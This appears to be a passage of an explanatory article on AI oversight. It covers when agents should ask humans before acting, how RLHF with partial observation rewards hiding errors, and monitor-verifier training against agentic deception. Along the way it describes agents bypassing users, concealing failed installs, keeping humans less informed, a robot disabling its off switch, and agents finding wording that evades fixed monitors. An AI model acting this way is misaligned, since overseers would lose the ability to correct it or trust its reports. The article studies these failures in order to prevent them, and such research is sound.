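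The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. That code suits her computer, but she would have refused it because she could not rule out that it was modern code, which would crash the computer.

| Policy | Code that runs | Average payoff |
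|---|---|---|
| Agent never asks | Legacy code on either version | 1/2 |
| Agent always asks | Either code on version 2.0 | 1 |
| Agent asks only about modern code | Everything except modern code on version 1.0 | 7/4 |
| Both share what they know | Only code that suits the version | 2 |

No policy without communication beats 7/4. So even when the human is rational and the agent wants exactly what she wants, they can do best if the agent sometimes bypasses her. But the agent could reach 2 by adding one word, "legacy" or "modern", to every request. Bypassing her helps here only because the prompt leaves out the fact she needs, as many one-line permission prompts do.

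A different problem arises if the payoffs change slightly, so that legacy code on version 2.0 loses more than 3 instead of 1. The agent's best policy is then to discard legacy code without asking, for an average payoff of 5/4, and the user would never learn that she had that option. Because nothing harmful happens, a record of the agent's actions might not reveal the problem either.

### Who can be left to decide

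Garber and colleagues call one side's observations redundant if they add no information about the situation beyond what the other side has observed. There is a best policy in which the agent always asks if its own observations are redundant, and one in which the agent never asks if the human's are. The better-informed side can still lack relevant information, as long as the other side lacks it too.

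In the cold store, a supervisor who has only the robot's "door closed" message knows nothing about the door that the robot does not, so the robot could decide that question for itself. If she also has a thermometer reading that the robot lacks, her information is no longer redundant. The same is true if she knows that tonight's stock is unusually valuable, because what she wants counts as information too. In the original off-switch game, the robot's only reason to wait is that the human knows what she wants.

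An agent will therefore rarely have good reason to treat a person's knowledge as redundant. It would have to know what she knows, and an overconfident agent is likely to misjudge that.

If the agent can report everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the human. The human can likewise leave the decision to the agent if she can report everything she has seen, including what she wants.

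### Why a better-informed human may get fewer questions

Garber and colleagues use a second version of the file example to show that an agent should not necessarily ask more often as the human learns more. The example now has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, and again only the agent knows the code's type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
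| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of her version number. She refuses if it is 1 and agrees if it is 2. The agent should always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose she sees the full number. She still refuses on version 1.0, where type B would be very harmful, but she agrees on version 1.1, where type B works well. This makes her better at judging type B but worse at judging type A, for which she gives the wrong answer on both versions.

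Over the three versions, asking her about type A yielded a total of 3 when she saw only one digit, but yields 1 now that she sees both. Running it without asking yields 2, so the agent should stop asking about type A and continue to ask about type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. If it kept asking about both, the average would be 7/6.

More information never lowers the average payoff when both sides play their best policies, but it can reduce the number of questions the agent asks. Giving the agent less information can also make it ask fewer questions. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant that cannot distinguish "some" bugs from "many" asks in fewer cases than one that can.

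Letting the agent send a short message can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an agent with three possible observations, represented here as types of code. Two types are often harmful and the third is mostly safe. An agent that can't describe the code should ask about all three. If it has two words, it should use them to distinguish the harmful types. That leaves no word for the safe type, so it runs that code without asking. The safe type can make up nearly all the code, so the agent can go from always asking to hardly ever asking. With a third word, it should go back to always asking.

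With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues published, the agent would do just as well by asking about everything and using one word for two of the types. Raising one of the payoffs slightly breaks this tie, so their general claim still holds.

Real people may also fail to consider why an agent asked about one thing and not another. Garber and colleagues model a human who ignores this, and find that the agent can still have reason to ask her less when she knows more. Giving her more information can even lower the average payoff, so an agent that shares her goals might have a reason to keep her less informed.

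### What happens without the assumptions

These results assume that asking the human a question has no downside, but a driverless car may block traffic while it waits for an answer. The models also cover only a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable its switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff table may not capture everything a person cares about, and she may then object to the "best" policy. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

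The assumption of shared goals matters most. Suppose the file-deleting agent gains 1 whenever its code runs, whatever happens to the computer. It has no reason to ask, because a refusal can only make it worse off. Letting it add a word to the request would not help, because it would use whichever word got more approvals, regardless of the code.

### An agent that gains by looking better than it is

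Developers can create such a difference in goals by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI system's behavior, and training makes the behavior they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those people see only part of the behavior.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. If it does, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

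Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 11, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Installing only the driver, without attempting CUDA, is worth 1. When the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or not tried, and so values the run at −2.

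| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Training on the evaluator's preferences therefore favors hiding errors, even if nobody intends this and the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the general result as an inequality, which they credit to Lang and colleagues. Let *J* be a policy's true average value and Δ its evaluation error, the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value. The policy that looks best must look at least as good as the policy that is best:

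*J*(looks best) + Δ(looks best) ≥ *J*(is best) + Δ(is best)

Rearranging gives

Δ(looks best) − Δ(is best) ≥ *J*(is best) − *J*(looks best).

A worse policy can win only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the better policy, by at least the difference in their true values. In the example, the evaluator overrates hiding by 1.5, and the difference in true value is 0.5.

A more suspicious evaluator could remove the incentive to hide errors, which disappears once she thinks a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion can also distort the agent's behavior. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time and she thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of concealing a failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but this leaves a silent log that looks worth −4.4 to her. Trying to install CUDA with errors showing is worth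 −2.5 and also looks worth −2.5 to her, so training favors this attempt, even though it will probably fail, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". They use "deceptive inflation" to mean looking better by increasing the evaluator's overestimate. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to an optimal policy that doesn't look best.

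### Modeling what the evaluator believes

Another remedy is to interpret the evaluator's feedback in light of what she thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can count her approval as support for grasping rather than for what the hand actually did.

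Lang and colleagues tried this idea in four small simulations in which they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the other, the CUDA example with even odds, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's preferences therefore gave no evidence that she valued the two policies differently.

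People can't realistically hold a probability for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the ball was grasped," with a strength for each. Even then, feedback can be ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator believes that the hand both grasped the ball and scratched the table in every video she sees, and rates each video 3. She might value the grasp at 5 and the scratch at −2, or the grasp at 3 and the scratch at 0. Her rating of a video in which she believes the hand only grasped the ball would show which. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the videos vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

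They also show that a model of her beliefs doesn't have to be exact if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. They suggest building one from a large AI model but have not tested this. As a simpler first step, evaluators could write beside each rating what they think the agent did, and developers could compare these notes with full records of a sample of runs.

### Adding a monitor and a verifier

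Li and colleagues instead give a second AI model, the monitor, the full record of the agent's work. The monitor either accuses the agent of a particular deception, quoting its evidence, or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks that the quotations appear in the record, then judges whether they support the accusation. If the accusation is correct, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty. The monitor loses points for a false accusation or a missed deception.

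They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent's best policy is honest if some honest policy has the highest true value and each dishonest policy's expected penalty is greater than the advantage it gains from evaluation error. In the CUDA example, this condition requires an average penalty above 1.5, although a penalty just above 1 would be enough because hiding errors appears to be worth only 1 more than showing them.

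An imperfect verifier can also work if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's average score for each report is off by less than half the reward for a correct accusation. Suppose that reward is 1 and the agent has been honest. The monitor should score 0 for reporting that the agent was honest and −1 for a false accusation. If the verifier on average scores the true report 0.6 too low and the false accusation 0.6 too high, the monitor gets −0.6 for telling the truth and −0.4 for lying, so it does better by lying.

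Li and colleagues tested the method on small AI models in three tasks. In a role-playing task, a user questioned agents with a hidden motive or mistake. In the other two tasks, question answering and online shopping, agents had access to forbidden shortcuts. The table gives the results for their largest agent, Qwen3-8B.

| Training method | Deception in role-playing | Use of forbidden answers | Shopping success without shortcuts |
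|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for task success only | 30.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Same monitor, but without training | 96.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that learns with the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Weaker monitor that learns with the agent | 5.6% | 0% | 85.2% |

A fixed monitor may fail because the agent keeps searching for wording that gets past it. When Li and colleagues tested another fixed monitor, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply. The result for the weaker monitor is encouraging, but its verifier was as large as the agent, so the experiment does not show that weak models alone can supervise a stronger one.

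The theorem also requires a limit on the verifier's error for every possible report, whereas Li and colleagues estimated the error from average rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted accusations. Their best verifier wrongly rejected about 9% of valid accusations. If those rejections cluster around one type of deception, the agent could learn to use that type.

### What a supervisor can do with these models

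Few supervisors could fill in a payoff table, and none can be certain that an agent shares their goals. Supervisors therefore cannot use the models to decide which permissions to grant, and an agent should not use them to justify bypassing someone. In the file example, acting without asking is best as part of a pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the user. The user could agree to her policy in advance by allowing the agent to run legacy code without asking and requiring it to ask about modern code. If she later upgrades to version 2.0, she should withdraw the permission for legacy code.

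The models are more useful for deciding what a request should contain. The user needs the one fact that would change her answer, and the file example shows that a longer message without that fact may not help her. She can also require the agent to list the options it rejected without asking her, since she would otherwise have no reason to look for them.

The supervisor cannot tell from her own approvals whether the agent shares her goals, because she will also approve an agent that has learned to look good. If the agent reports that it has deleted the files, she should check the folder herself.
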